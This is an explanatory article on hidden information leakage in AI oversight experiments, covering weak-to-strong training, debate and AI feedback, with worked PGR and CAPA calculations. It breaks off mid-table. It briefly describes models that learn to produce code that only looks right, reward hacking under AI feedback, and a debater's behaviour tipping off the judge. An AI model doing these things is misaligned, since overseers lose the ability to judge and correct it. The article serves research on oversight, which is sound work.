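# Hidden leakage between supervisor and student in AI oversight experiments

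## How oversight experiments work and where information can leak

An oversight experiment tests whether a weaker supervisor can train or judge a stronger AI model, called the student. The supervisor is a person or model that provides labels, scores or verdicts. Nearly all of these experiments use language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write text themselves. The wider research problem, called scalable oversight, is how people can keep supervising AI systems that are better than they are at the task.

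Leakage occurs when information reaches the student or the judge, or influences the experimenter's choices, even though the experiment assumes it does not. The same high score can result from good teaching by the supervisor, from the student having met the task before, or from someone consulting the answer key along the way.

### Why weak models supervise strong ones

Developers steer today's models largely by having people compare outputs and then reinforcing the ones those people prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse. People who cannot follow the code cannot rate it reliably, and a model trained on their ratings may learn to write code that only looks right.

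A task that no person can do or check has no answer key, so researchers can't score an oversight experiment that uses one. Instead, they choose a task for which they have the correct answers, called the ground truth. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor, and a stronger model stands in for the system that is more capable than people. The method under test should not use the ground truth, because people in the real situation would not have it.

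*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with human supervisors. Ajeya Cotra had proposed the design the year before and called it "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they evaluate how well the non-experts did.

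Many later experiments replace the non-experts with a weak model and the experts with a fixed set of labels. This is cheaper and faster, but it makes the separation harder to enforce. An experimenter can tell human participants not to look anything up, but often cannot inspect a language model's training history.

### Three designs

**Weak-to-strong training.** *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design at OpenAI. The experimenter fine-tunes a small model on ground truth, which means training it further on correctly labelled examples of one task. This model becomes the supervisor and labels a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes. A larger model, the student, then trains on those labels. Another copy of the larger model trains on ground truth, and its score, called the strong ceiling, is an estimate of what the student could do with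 perfect supervision. The experimenter holds the ground truth and uses it to train the supervisor, set the ceiling and mark the final test. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the design with openly available models, keeps these uses apart by splitting the data into four sets. The supervisor's training set and the test set have correct labels. The student's training set has only the supervisor's labels, as does the validation set, which is used to decide when to stop the student's training.

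*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed **debate**, a zero-sum game in which two AI models see a question, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge decides who has won. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper's example is the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch two copies of the program play on to the end and count the score. In the experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), each question has two possible answers and each debater defends one of them before a judge, usually a weaker language model. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for a single answer, the wrong one half of the time. The experimenter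 uses the dataset's ground-truth labels to assign the sides and mark the judge's verdicts, but the judge should not have access to those labels.

A debate can help a judge only if the judge lacks information or ability that the debaters have. Some experiments use information asymmetry, where the debaters read a text that is hidden from the judge, who sees only the passages they quote. Others show the judge the whole problem and rely on the judge being less capable than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does this with programming and logic tasks. In both designs, the experimenter needs to know how well the judge would do without help. The naive baseline is the judge's accuracy when it sees only the question and the answer options.

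**AI feedback.** In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each and shifts towards those that earned more. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model write two responses to a prompt and asked a model which better fitted a written principle. It used many such choices to train a preference model, which scores individual responses, and used the score as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's votes directly as the reward, without a preference model. Whether the experimenters have the ground truth depends on the task. Harmlessness has no answer key, so Bai and colleagues trained without human labels for it and had crowdworkers compare the resulting models. For mathematics problems,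 the experimenters have reference answers. The 2026 experiment uses them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that trains on them and whose performance serves as the ceiling.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual yardstick for weak-to-strong training, which OpenAI's 2023 experiments introduced, is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

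The weak score is the supervisor's own score. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. PGR can fall outside this range, for instance when the student does worse than its supervisor.

Suppose a supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, a student gets 75%, and the strong ceiling is 80%. The student has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. Now suppose leakage added five points to one of these scores. The clean PGR, calculated after removing those points, depends on which score they inflated.

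| Leakage added 5 points to | Clean weak score | Clean student score | Clean ceiling | Clean PGR | The reported 0.75 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the student alone | 60 | 70 | 80 | 0.50 | too high |
| student and ceiling | 60 | 70 | 75 | 0.67 | too high |
| all three | 55 | 70 | 75 | 0.75 | correct |
| the weak supervisor alone | 55 | 75 | 80 | 0.80 | too low |
| the ceiling alone | 60 | 75 | 75 | 1.00 | too low |

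Five leaked points can make a mediocre result look good, leave it unchanged, or hide a perfect one, so showing that a model had seen some of the test material is not enough to show how the leak affected the result. Suppose leakage adds *w* points to the weak score, *s* to the student's score and *c* to the ceiling. As long as the ceiling stays above the weak score, the reported performance gap recovered (PGR) is too high when *s* − *w* is greater than the clean PGR multiplied by (*c* − *w*), and too low when it is smaller.

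Leakage distorts the PGR more when the supervisor and ceiling models are closely matched. One point of leakage in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.05 if the gap between those models is 20 points, and by 0.20 if the gap is five points.

Some papers define PGR with a different zero point. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues replaced the weak score with the score of a student trained by plain AI feedback. A PGR of 0 there means that debate added nothing to AI feedback, not that the student was no better than its judge.

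### Four routes of leakage

The oldest worry is pretraining leakage, in which the student has already seen the task, or human-level performance on it, during pretraining. This is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, most of it written by people. Burns and colleagues, for example, think it highly likely that simple science questions like those in one of their tests appear in some form in their models' pretraining data. A future system that outperforms people would not have seen a comparable record of superhuman answers, so its abilities may be harder to bring out than the experiment suggests.

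Contamination is narrower than pretraining leakage. It means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, so the model can score by recalling them. Removing the exact questions fixes contamination but does little about pretraining leakage, because the pretraining text still contains thousands of similar questions with good answers.

Information can also leak when supervisor and student come from the same model family, a set of models from one developer that share architecture and much of their training data. Experimenters often choose both from one family because it gives them a convenient range of sizes. In the 2026 debate-training experiment, for instance, judge and student both belong to Google's Gemini 2.5 family. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists shared weights, data and training processes as reasons why the outputs of AI systems may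 be more correlated than those of people. A judge and a student with the same blind spots will agree on some wrong answers, and the agreement alone doesn't show whether it came from checking or from their common origin. If the experimenter measures the student by the judge's scores, the student looks better than it is. If the experimenter marks against ground truth instead, the student may score worse because training rewarded its errors.

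Choosing models from two developers, as EleutherAI did with a Qwen supervisor and a Llama student, weakens this link but probably does not remove it, because developers train on much of the same public text.

Ground truth can also enter through the experimenter's decisions about which method to keep, how long to train and which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) to report. If the correct answers guide these choices, they shape the result even though the student never trains on them. In a real case without labels, nobody could identify the best moment to stop, as Kenton and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let the AI agents that developed their methods submit predictions for scoring without limit, which they say effectively turned the test set into a validation set.

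The effect can be large even if nobody cheats. Suppose a researcher trains twenty copies of a student by the same method, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the twenty will score, on average, almost 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting only that one adds nearly four points. In the worked example above, this raises PGR by about 0.19. Unless the researcher picks the supervisor and the ceiling model in the same way, the whole gain goes to the student's score, where it inflates PGR most.

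Finally, the judge may already know the answer. Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten human participants from the results because the two did so well unaided that they probably had nothing to gain from the model. The problem is harder to see when the judge is a language model. Hiding an article from the judge achieves little if the judge can answer from general knowledge, and Kenton and colleagues note that the article may be unnecessary for one of their 2024 reading tasks.

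If a judge picks the right one of two answers 75% of the time after a debate, the debate seems to add 25 points over blind guessing, which would score 50%. But if the naive baseline, the judge's accuracy without the debate, is 65%, the debate adds only 10 points. A knowledgeable judge can also make debate look weaker than it is, because debate can't improve accuracy on questions the judge would have got right anyway.

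The judge may also learn the answer during the experiment. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) advises against telling a debater that it is defending the wrong side, because the debater may then give up or behave in some subtly different way. The judge can then infer the answer from that behaviour without weighing any argument. Judge accuracy would be excellent, but the protocol would be useless for questions that nobody has labels for.

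### Leakage and the student's own knowledge

Weak-to-strong training depends on the student already knowing more than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues say the supervisor's job is to "elicit what the strong model already knows". They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the weak labels need only bring out that knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into a mathematical model, where pretraining supplies the starting point from which a student can outperform its supervisor.

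The useful test for leakage is whether the same information would be present in the situation the experiment imitates. A future system will have broad abilities from its training, so the design intends for the student to draw on such abilities. That system's supervisors will not have an answer key for choosing checkpoints, so an experimenter who uses one breaks the analogy. Pretraining is harder to judge because the text that taught the student science also contained many science questions with their answers, and the two cannot be cleanly separated. An experimenter can search for particular test items or pick tasks that memory alone will not solve. The remaining success comes partly from understanding and partly from having seen people do the same task, and a PGR does not measure how much comes from each.

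## OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues announced their weak-to-strong results on 14 December 2023. Their main claim was that a model about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could bring out most of the abilities of GPT-4, then the company's strongest model. This claim is based on one of the three kinds of task they tested. Students recovered much less on the other two, and on all three they had advantages that the student in the real problem may lack.

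### The tasks and the results

The experiments used base models, which have only been pretrained. Supervisors and students all came from the GPT-4 family, so they shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, sentiment and simple science. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. They trained the supervisor on one half of a dataset and had it label the other half for the student. They kept items that shared a question or passage in the same half, so the supervisor never labelled near-copies of its own training examples.

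In the chess tasks, a model received the moves leading up to a position and had to predict the best next move. In the reward modelling task, it received a conversation with two possible replies and had to predict which one a person had preferred. These comparisons came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

The simplest method, which the paper calls naive fine-tuning, trains the student on the weak labels as they are. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor, and about a quarter under the smallest supervisor. In chess, recovery depended on how closely matched the supervisor and student were. It was above 40% for some closely matched pairs and close to zero for the smallest supervisors. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

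A change to the training objective helped a great deal on the language tasks. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which here is the cross-entropy (CE), a measure of how far the student's prediction is from a target. The confidence loss adds a second target, the student's own current answer rounded to a plain yes or no:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

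The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. This reduces the penalty on a student that confidently disagrees with its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR across the 22 datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it.

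The rounding step leaks a little information about the true labels. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch came out as yes. That proportion was correct because they had used the true labels to balance the datasets. They found that this threshold had little effect for most pairs of models but made a significant difference in a few settings. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the proportion from the weak labels, which would remove the leak.

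### What the models had already seen

Burns and colleagues think many of the tasks appeared in their models' pretraining data, at least indirectly, through questions on online forums or slightly different versions of the same task. Their comparison of fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the language tasks gives some support to this. The prompts contained an instruction and either no worked examples or five. Most models did badly when prompted, but on many of the tasks the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples as with fine-tuning.

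The pattern was similar when the supervisor labelled the five examples. Prompting the largest students with these examples matched or beat naive weak-to-strong training, although training with the confidence loss was generally better still. Burns and colleagues suspect that earlier exposure to a task helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

A capable model can also pick up a new task from five examples, so good prompting results don't prove that it had seen the task before. But there is independent evidence that prior exposure mattered for models of that period. *Task Contamination* (2023) examined 16 classification tasks and found that, on tasks that could not have been in their training data, prompted models rarely did better than always giving the most common answer. It attributes some of the apparent progress from early GPT-3 models to GPT-3.5 to contamination.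 GPT-4 was more capable than these models and may have coped better with new tasks.

Finding a dataset in the pretraining text doesn't show how much it raised a model's score. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) searched for signs of two benchmarks, including HellaSwag, one of the 22 datasets in OpenAI's experiments. Models were generally more likely to answer an item correctly if it had appeared in their pretraining data, but they still got some of the leaked items wrong.

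The effect of leakage on PGR depends on how much it raised the scores of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. All three learned from the same pretraining data, but leakage probably raised their scores by different amounts. A small supervisor probably retains less of that data, and the ceiling model has correct labels to learn from anyway. The student has to work out the task from labels that are sometimes wrong, so recognising a familiar task would help it most. This would make PGR too high, as Burns and colleagues also expect, though they did not estimate by how much.

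The leakage would probably be worse if the experiment were repeated with newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark contamination has spread from the later stages of training to base models, which serve as the students in this experiment. In one of its tests on coding tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a recent Chinese model, showed possible knowledge of hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks during ordinary problem solving, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

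According to an appendix to the 2023 paper, the pretraining data contained records of chess games by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, which means strong amateurs and better. The experimenters wrote the puzzles in the same notation. They point out that a game record gives the move somebody played, whereas the solution to a puzzle is the best move. That is a real difference, but good players often play the best move. The puzzles also came from Lichess, a chess website that builds its puzzles from real games, so the pretraining data may have included some of the positions along with the move that followed.

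The same appendix compares the students with models of the same size that had no chess training after pretraining. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than these untrained models, so weak supervision had made them worse at chess. PGR can hide this decline because its zero point is the supervisor's score. Suppose a supervisor solves 10% of the puzzles, the untrained strong model 40%, the student 30% and the ceiling model 60%. PGR is then 0.4, which looks like a success, although training lowered the student's score by ten percentage points.

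In the reward modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues may have introduced a leak by fine-tuning the student, before the weak-to-strong step, to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the comparison data. This text included the replies people had rejected but did not mark them as rejected, so the student did not see the preference labels. But people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student trained on text that its supervisor could not have produced. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the same kind of leakage as in pretraining. Using only replies from weaker models would prevent it, but they left that for later work.

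### Ground truth in the experimenters' decisions

Burns and colleagues scored their methods against ground truth many times while developing them. To limit leakage from this scoring, they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets throughout the project, and tuned their methods' settings only on smaller models and eight datasets. These limits were much stricter than those in Anthropic's later work on the same problem, which gave AI agents unlimited scoring. The median of nearly 80% includes the eight tuning datasets, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain it because the student was GPT-4, which was not used for tuning.

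Holding back data does not help with choosing between methods. The paper's main figure shows the best method for each kind of task: the confidence loss for language, the extra fine-tuning for reward modelling and bootstrapping for chess. In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. It worked well for chess, helped only a little in early language experiments and did nothing for reward modelling. Burns and colleagues could see which method worked best because they had the correct answers. People supervising a system on tasks they cannot check would have no sure way to tell which of the three suits their problem.

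Burns and colleagues also measure the effect of using ground-truth labels to choose when to stop training. A student in these experiments often learns the task first and its supervisor's mistakes later. When the gap between the two models is large, the student's accuracy can peak and start to fall before it has seen all the training data once. Stopping at the peak therefore gives a more accurate student, but the paper calls using the true test labels to find that point "cheating".

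| Task and training method | Compared with | PGR gained by stopping on ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Language, naive | end of training | about 15 points |
| Language, naive | stopping on weak labels | about 10 points |
| Language, naive, large gaps only | stopping on weak labels | about 15 points |
| Language, confidence loss, large gaps only | stopping on weak labels | about 5 points |
| Reward modelling, naive | end of training | about 5 points |

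A small part of the gain from stopping training at the best moment comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Most of it seems to be real, because the gain is smaller with the confidence loss, which makes students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

The main results do not include these gains. Language students stopped training based on their agreement with weak labels on separate examples, while chess and reward-modelling students trained for a fixed time. The PGR of 30–40% for reward modelling does depend on cheating, because it combines the extra fine-tuning with stopping based on ground truth. Burns and colleagues present it as an illustration of what perfect stopping might achieve, so it is not comparable to the clean language results.

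In theory, how much it matters when training stops depends on the setting. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a simplified image-recognition network mathematically. With plenty of data, the student reaches a point early in training where it fits every correctly labelled example and none of the wrongly labelled ones. Stopping there makes the student better than its supervisor. The paper also finds that early stopping is not strictly necessary when the training set is finite, though it is necessary in another theoretical study the paper discusses, which assumes unlimited data.

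### Students that could not copy their supervisors

Burns and colleagues also worry that a future system would know its supervisor in detail, which their students did not. They call this problem, the opposite of leakage, imitation saliency.

A future system will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will be good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. If people then train it on labels with systematic mistakes, it could fit those labels very well by predicting what a person would answer. Its answers would then be only human-level, even if it were capable of better ones. The student models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small language models, so their supervisors' mistakes were harder for them to learn. This difficulty may explain some of the students' improvement over their supervisors.

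The experiments support this explanation. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students, even though training rewarded agreement and the larger models had more capacity to learn the mistakes. To see what would happen if copying were easy, Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's answer in every prompt and asked what the student thought. The student could then match its supervisor perfectly by repeating that answer.

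Nearly all of the weak-to-strong effect disappeared. Average PGR was 0.002 with naive training, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046 (±0.108), compared with around 0.8. A few individual tasks still showed a clear improvement.

In a second test, which left the prompt unchanged, the experimenters trained simple classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the experimenters replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random, unpredictable ones, the student was far more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

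Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt is an extreme case, since a real system would have to predict its human raters' answers and would sometimes be wrong. But the two tests show that a high PGR depends on the truth being easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. That could be false for a system that has learned from human text and gets its labels from people. The problem may also be worse in repeats of the 2023 design, because recent pretraining data contains a lot of text written by language models.

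### An image experiment without labels in pretraining

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment to check whether the effect requires pretraining leakage. The task was to name the object in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two versions of DINO, a vision system that learns from images without labels, so neither had seen an example of the task in pretraining.

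AlexNet labelled 40,000 pictures. The experimenters left the DINO models unchanged and used these labels to train only a simple classifier on each model's features. They did the same with the true labels to obtain the ceilings, then tested everything on another 10,000 pictures.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO with ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
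| DINO with ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat their supervisor by a clear margin. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having already seen people's answers to the same task. The student and supervisor also do not need to be closely related, since AlexNet and DINO have very different designs and training methods.

The experiment does not estimate how much leakage inflated the language results. Its PGR of around 50% is similar to the naive language results with GPT-4, but a simple classifier on fixed image features is too different from a fine-tuned language model for the similarity to mean much.

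The images also carried some information about the task. DINO had learned from ImageNet pictures without their labels, but people had collected those pictures to illustrate the same thousand categories. One student also trained for 20 passes through the data and the other for five. If their accuracy on true labels guided that choice, some ground truth entered there as well.

### Is drawing out pretrained knowledge the point?

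A defender of the method can reply that pretraining is supposed to help, since the aim is to draw out what a model already knows. Yao and colleagues' 2026 theory, in which pretraining is a precondition of the effect, offers a way to examine this reply.

The theory represents both a model and the correct solution as directions in a space with *d* dimensions. The supervisor points partly in the correct direction. A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which is almost at right angles to the correct one when *d* is large. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that training from there makes practically no progress, even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to *d*.

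Pretraining gives the student a better start. The theory represents it by principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which a set of data varies most. If this direction is close enough to the correct one, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the solution more strongly than the supervisor's mistakes pull it away. Its expected squared distance from the solution after *T* training steps is then at most

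(1 − *r*)^*T* × *D*₀ + [1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*] × *D*∞

plus a term that vanishes as *d* grows. *D*₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region and *r* is a small positive number that depends on the learning rate. As training goes on, the first part shrinks and the bound approaches *D*∞, which is larger when the supervisor is more biased. The student can therefore improve on its supervisor, but the supervisor's bias still limits how close it is sure to get.

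One feature of this theory supports the defender's case. Principal component analysis uses only the data, not the answers, so the student learns how the data is organised without seeing any solved examples. In the theory, that is enough for weak-to-strong training to work.

The claim that pretraining is necessary is less secure. The theory assumes tasks so hard that a randomly initialised student cannot learn them from the available examples, so it assumes much of what it concludes. Other theories with different assumptions find the effect without pretraining. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, for example, the student starts from scratch and succeeds because it can represent patterns that its supervisor cannot. Yao and colleagues accept these results and limit their own claim to large language models.

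Yao and colleagues also tested that claim on real models. Some developers of open models publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so researchers can see when the effect appears. The study used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, and smaller models of about a billion parameters as supervisors. The tasks were to predict which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful. For roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the students did not beat their supervisor. Performance then improved and eventually levelled off.

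This shows that a language model needs a good deal of pretraining before it can outperform a weak supervisor on these tasks. But part of the explanation is that the supervisor stayed the same throughout, and a seven-billion-parameter model near the start of pretraining is not yet strong. An early student may have failed because it had learned too little to outperform any supervisor, whatever labels it received.

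Yao and colleagues looked for a more specific cause in the models' internal features. At each of the first 50 checkpoints, they measured how well a linear classifier could read the correct answer from the model's features, and compared this with the weak-to-strong student's performance. The classifier's accuracy accounted for between 44% and 90% of the variation in the student's performance, depending on the model and task, while a general measure of pretraining progress accounted for 26–45%. The close link is not very surprising, because the students in this experiment were themselves linear classifiers on top of an unchanged model, trained on weak labels instead of correct ones.

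Comparing checkpoints cannot show whether the students relied on general knowledge or on having seen similar judgments, because both increase during pretraining. Later checkpoints were trained on more text of every kind, including arguments about which answer is helpful or offensive. Exact copies of the test items do not explain Pythia's results, since its pretraining text dates from 2020, two years before the test datasets came out.

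The defender is therefore right that pretrained knowledge is a legitimate source of the effect, and the DINO experiment shows that this knowledge need not include labelled answers. The reply is weaker as a defence of the numbers, because GPT-4 was trained on human answers to tasks much like those in the test and only had to identify which familiar task its supervisor was labelling. A system that surpasses people may have learned its best skills by trial and error, and a PGR of 80% on common-sense questions is little evidence of how well weak labels would elicit those skills.

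### EleutherAI's replication with open models

EleutherAI's replication used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is from a different model family and about sixteen times as large. Using two families removed the shared GPT-4 pretraining dataset as a possible explanation for the 2023 results, and using weak labels to decide when to stop training removed any use of ground truth in that decision as another.

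EleutherAI reproduced the basic effect. It used the same 22 datasets, one of them in two versions, and added two more to make 25. The student outperformed its supervisor on 21. EleutherAI excluded the other four because all the models scored above 0.999 out of 1 on them, which left no gap to recover.

One of the four was OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A model with half a billion parameters would not normally answer these almost perfectly, even after fine-tuning. Probably either something in the prepared data gave the answers away or the questions had been in the pretraining text. If the supervisor had scored slightly lower, the dataset would have stayed in the experiment, and its PGR would have meant very little.

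EleutherAI could not confirm the large benefit of the confidence loss. The loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This is consistent with OpenAI's result, which came from a much wider gap between models. EleutherAI estimates that OpenAI's results also show little effect for models about the size of its own. The jump from 25% to nearly 80% therefore remains a finding about very large students in one private model family.

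Several other attempts to improve the student also failed, including having it relabel its own training data and removing examples with doubtful labels. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. One would expect this if the tasks were familiar and easy to recognise, but it would also fit a student that had reached the limit of its abilities.

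The replication does not address pretraining leakage. The datasets had been public for years when Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 came out in 2024, so both models were at least as likely as GPT-4 to have been trained on them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which studies the overlap between supervisor and student errors, follows EleutherAI's set-up and uses 15 of the same tasks.

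EleutherAI concludes that weak-to-strong training is not a complete solution to oversight, because the results varied so much between datasets. Even when a student generalises as intended, somebody has to verify this against a more reliable source of truth than the supervisor who provided the labels.

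## Shared mistakes between supervisor and student

Weak-to-strong results may vary so much between datasets because supervisor and student make the same mistakes on some tasks and different ones on others. Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues tested this idea in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by measuring how similar models' mistakes are. Students gained less from supervisors whose mistakes were similar to their own, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to theirs.

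### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Counting how often two models give the same answer is misleading, because accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this, but it counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ. Goel and colleagues developed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for each model's confidence.

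The calculation starts with observed agreement, *c*_obs. This is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products gives this chance for a single question.

The next step is to work out how much two independent models would agree. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. Independent models would both be right with probability *p*₁*p*₂ and both be wrong with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). CAPA assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, so with *n* options, two wrong models coincide in one case out of *n* − 1:

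*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*n* − 1)

CAPA is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Positive values, up to 1, mean they agree more often, and negative values mean they agree less often.

Take two invented models and four questions, each with one correct answer and two wrong ones, X and Y.

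| Question | Model 1 (correct, X, Y) | Model 2 (correct, X, Y) | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last column averages 0.505, which is *c*_obs. Model 1 gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.60 and model 2 gives it 0.45, so *c*_exp is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55 / 2 = 0.38. CAPA is therefore (0.505 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.20.

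On question 3, both models' top answer is X, which is wrong. If model 2's top answer were instead Y, which is also wrong, with its 0.7 and 0.1 swapped, the sum for that question would drop to 0.17 and CAPA to 0.03. Neither model's accuracy would change, and error consistency would stay at 0.5 because it depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is a weakness. Models that have nothing in common can choose the same misleading option, and CAPA counts this as similarity. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoid the problem by estimating chance agreement separately for each question, from how often other models' wrong answers coincide. The problem doesn't affect the weak-to-strong tasks, which have only one wrong option.

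### Similarity and the gain from training

The training study used four supervisors with one to three billion parameters and three students with seven to nine billion. The students came from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Three of the supervisors were smaller models from the same families, and the fourth was Microsoft's phi-2. Goel and colleagues trained all 12 pairs on 15 yes-or-no tasks with OpenAI's confidence loss, for a total of 180 training runs.

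They calculated CAPA for each supervisor-student pair before the weak-to-strong step. They measured gain as the student's final accuracy minus its accuracy before that step, whereas PGR subtracts the supervisor's score.

The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so students gained much less on tasks where their mistakes resembled the supervisor's. This is partly because a supervisor that is far more accurate than the student has more to teach and also gives answers that differ more from the student's. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. The first correlation corresponds to about 72% of the variation in gain, and the second to about 12% of the variation that remains after the control.

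CAPA varied mainly from task to task and differed little between pairs of models on the same task, so the study's 180 runs are closer to 15 independent observations than to 180. The study therefore provides more evidence about tasks than about the choice of supervisor, and it does not establish that replacing a related supervisor with an unrelated one would raise the gain.

Goel and colleagues dropped three other supervisors because students lost accuracy on some tasks after training on their labels. These supervisors were less accurate than the students had been before this training. The remaining supervisors were on average 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the students, so they were weak only in the sense of being smaller. People who supervise a system that already outperforms them may be more like the excluded supervisors.

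### Where the student's correct answers came from

| Model | Average accuracy | Points above the student's start |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% | – |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| Usual ceiling: strong model trained on ground truth | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Combined ceiling | 89.2% | +14.1 |

The combined ceiling counts an item as correct if either the supervisor or the usual ceiling model gets it right. PGR calculated from these averages is 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the combined ceiling.

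Goel and colleagues propose that weak labels both elicit what the student already knows and pass on knowledge from the supervisor that the student lacks. To separate the two effects, they grouped the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each answered correctly, and measured the trained student's accuracy on each group.

| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
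| **Supervisor right** | about 97% | 42.2% |
| **Supervisor wrong** | 71.9% | about 12% |

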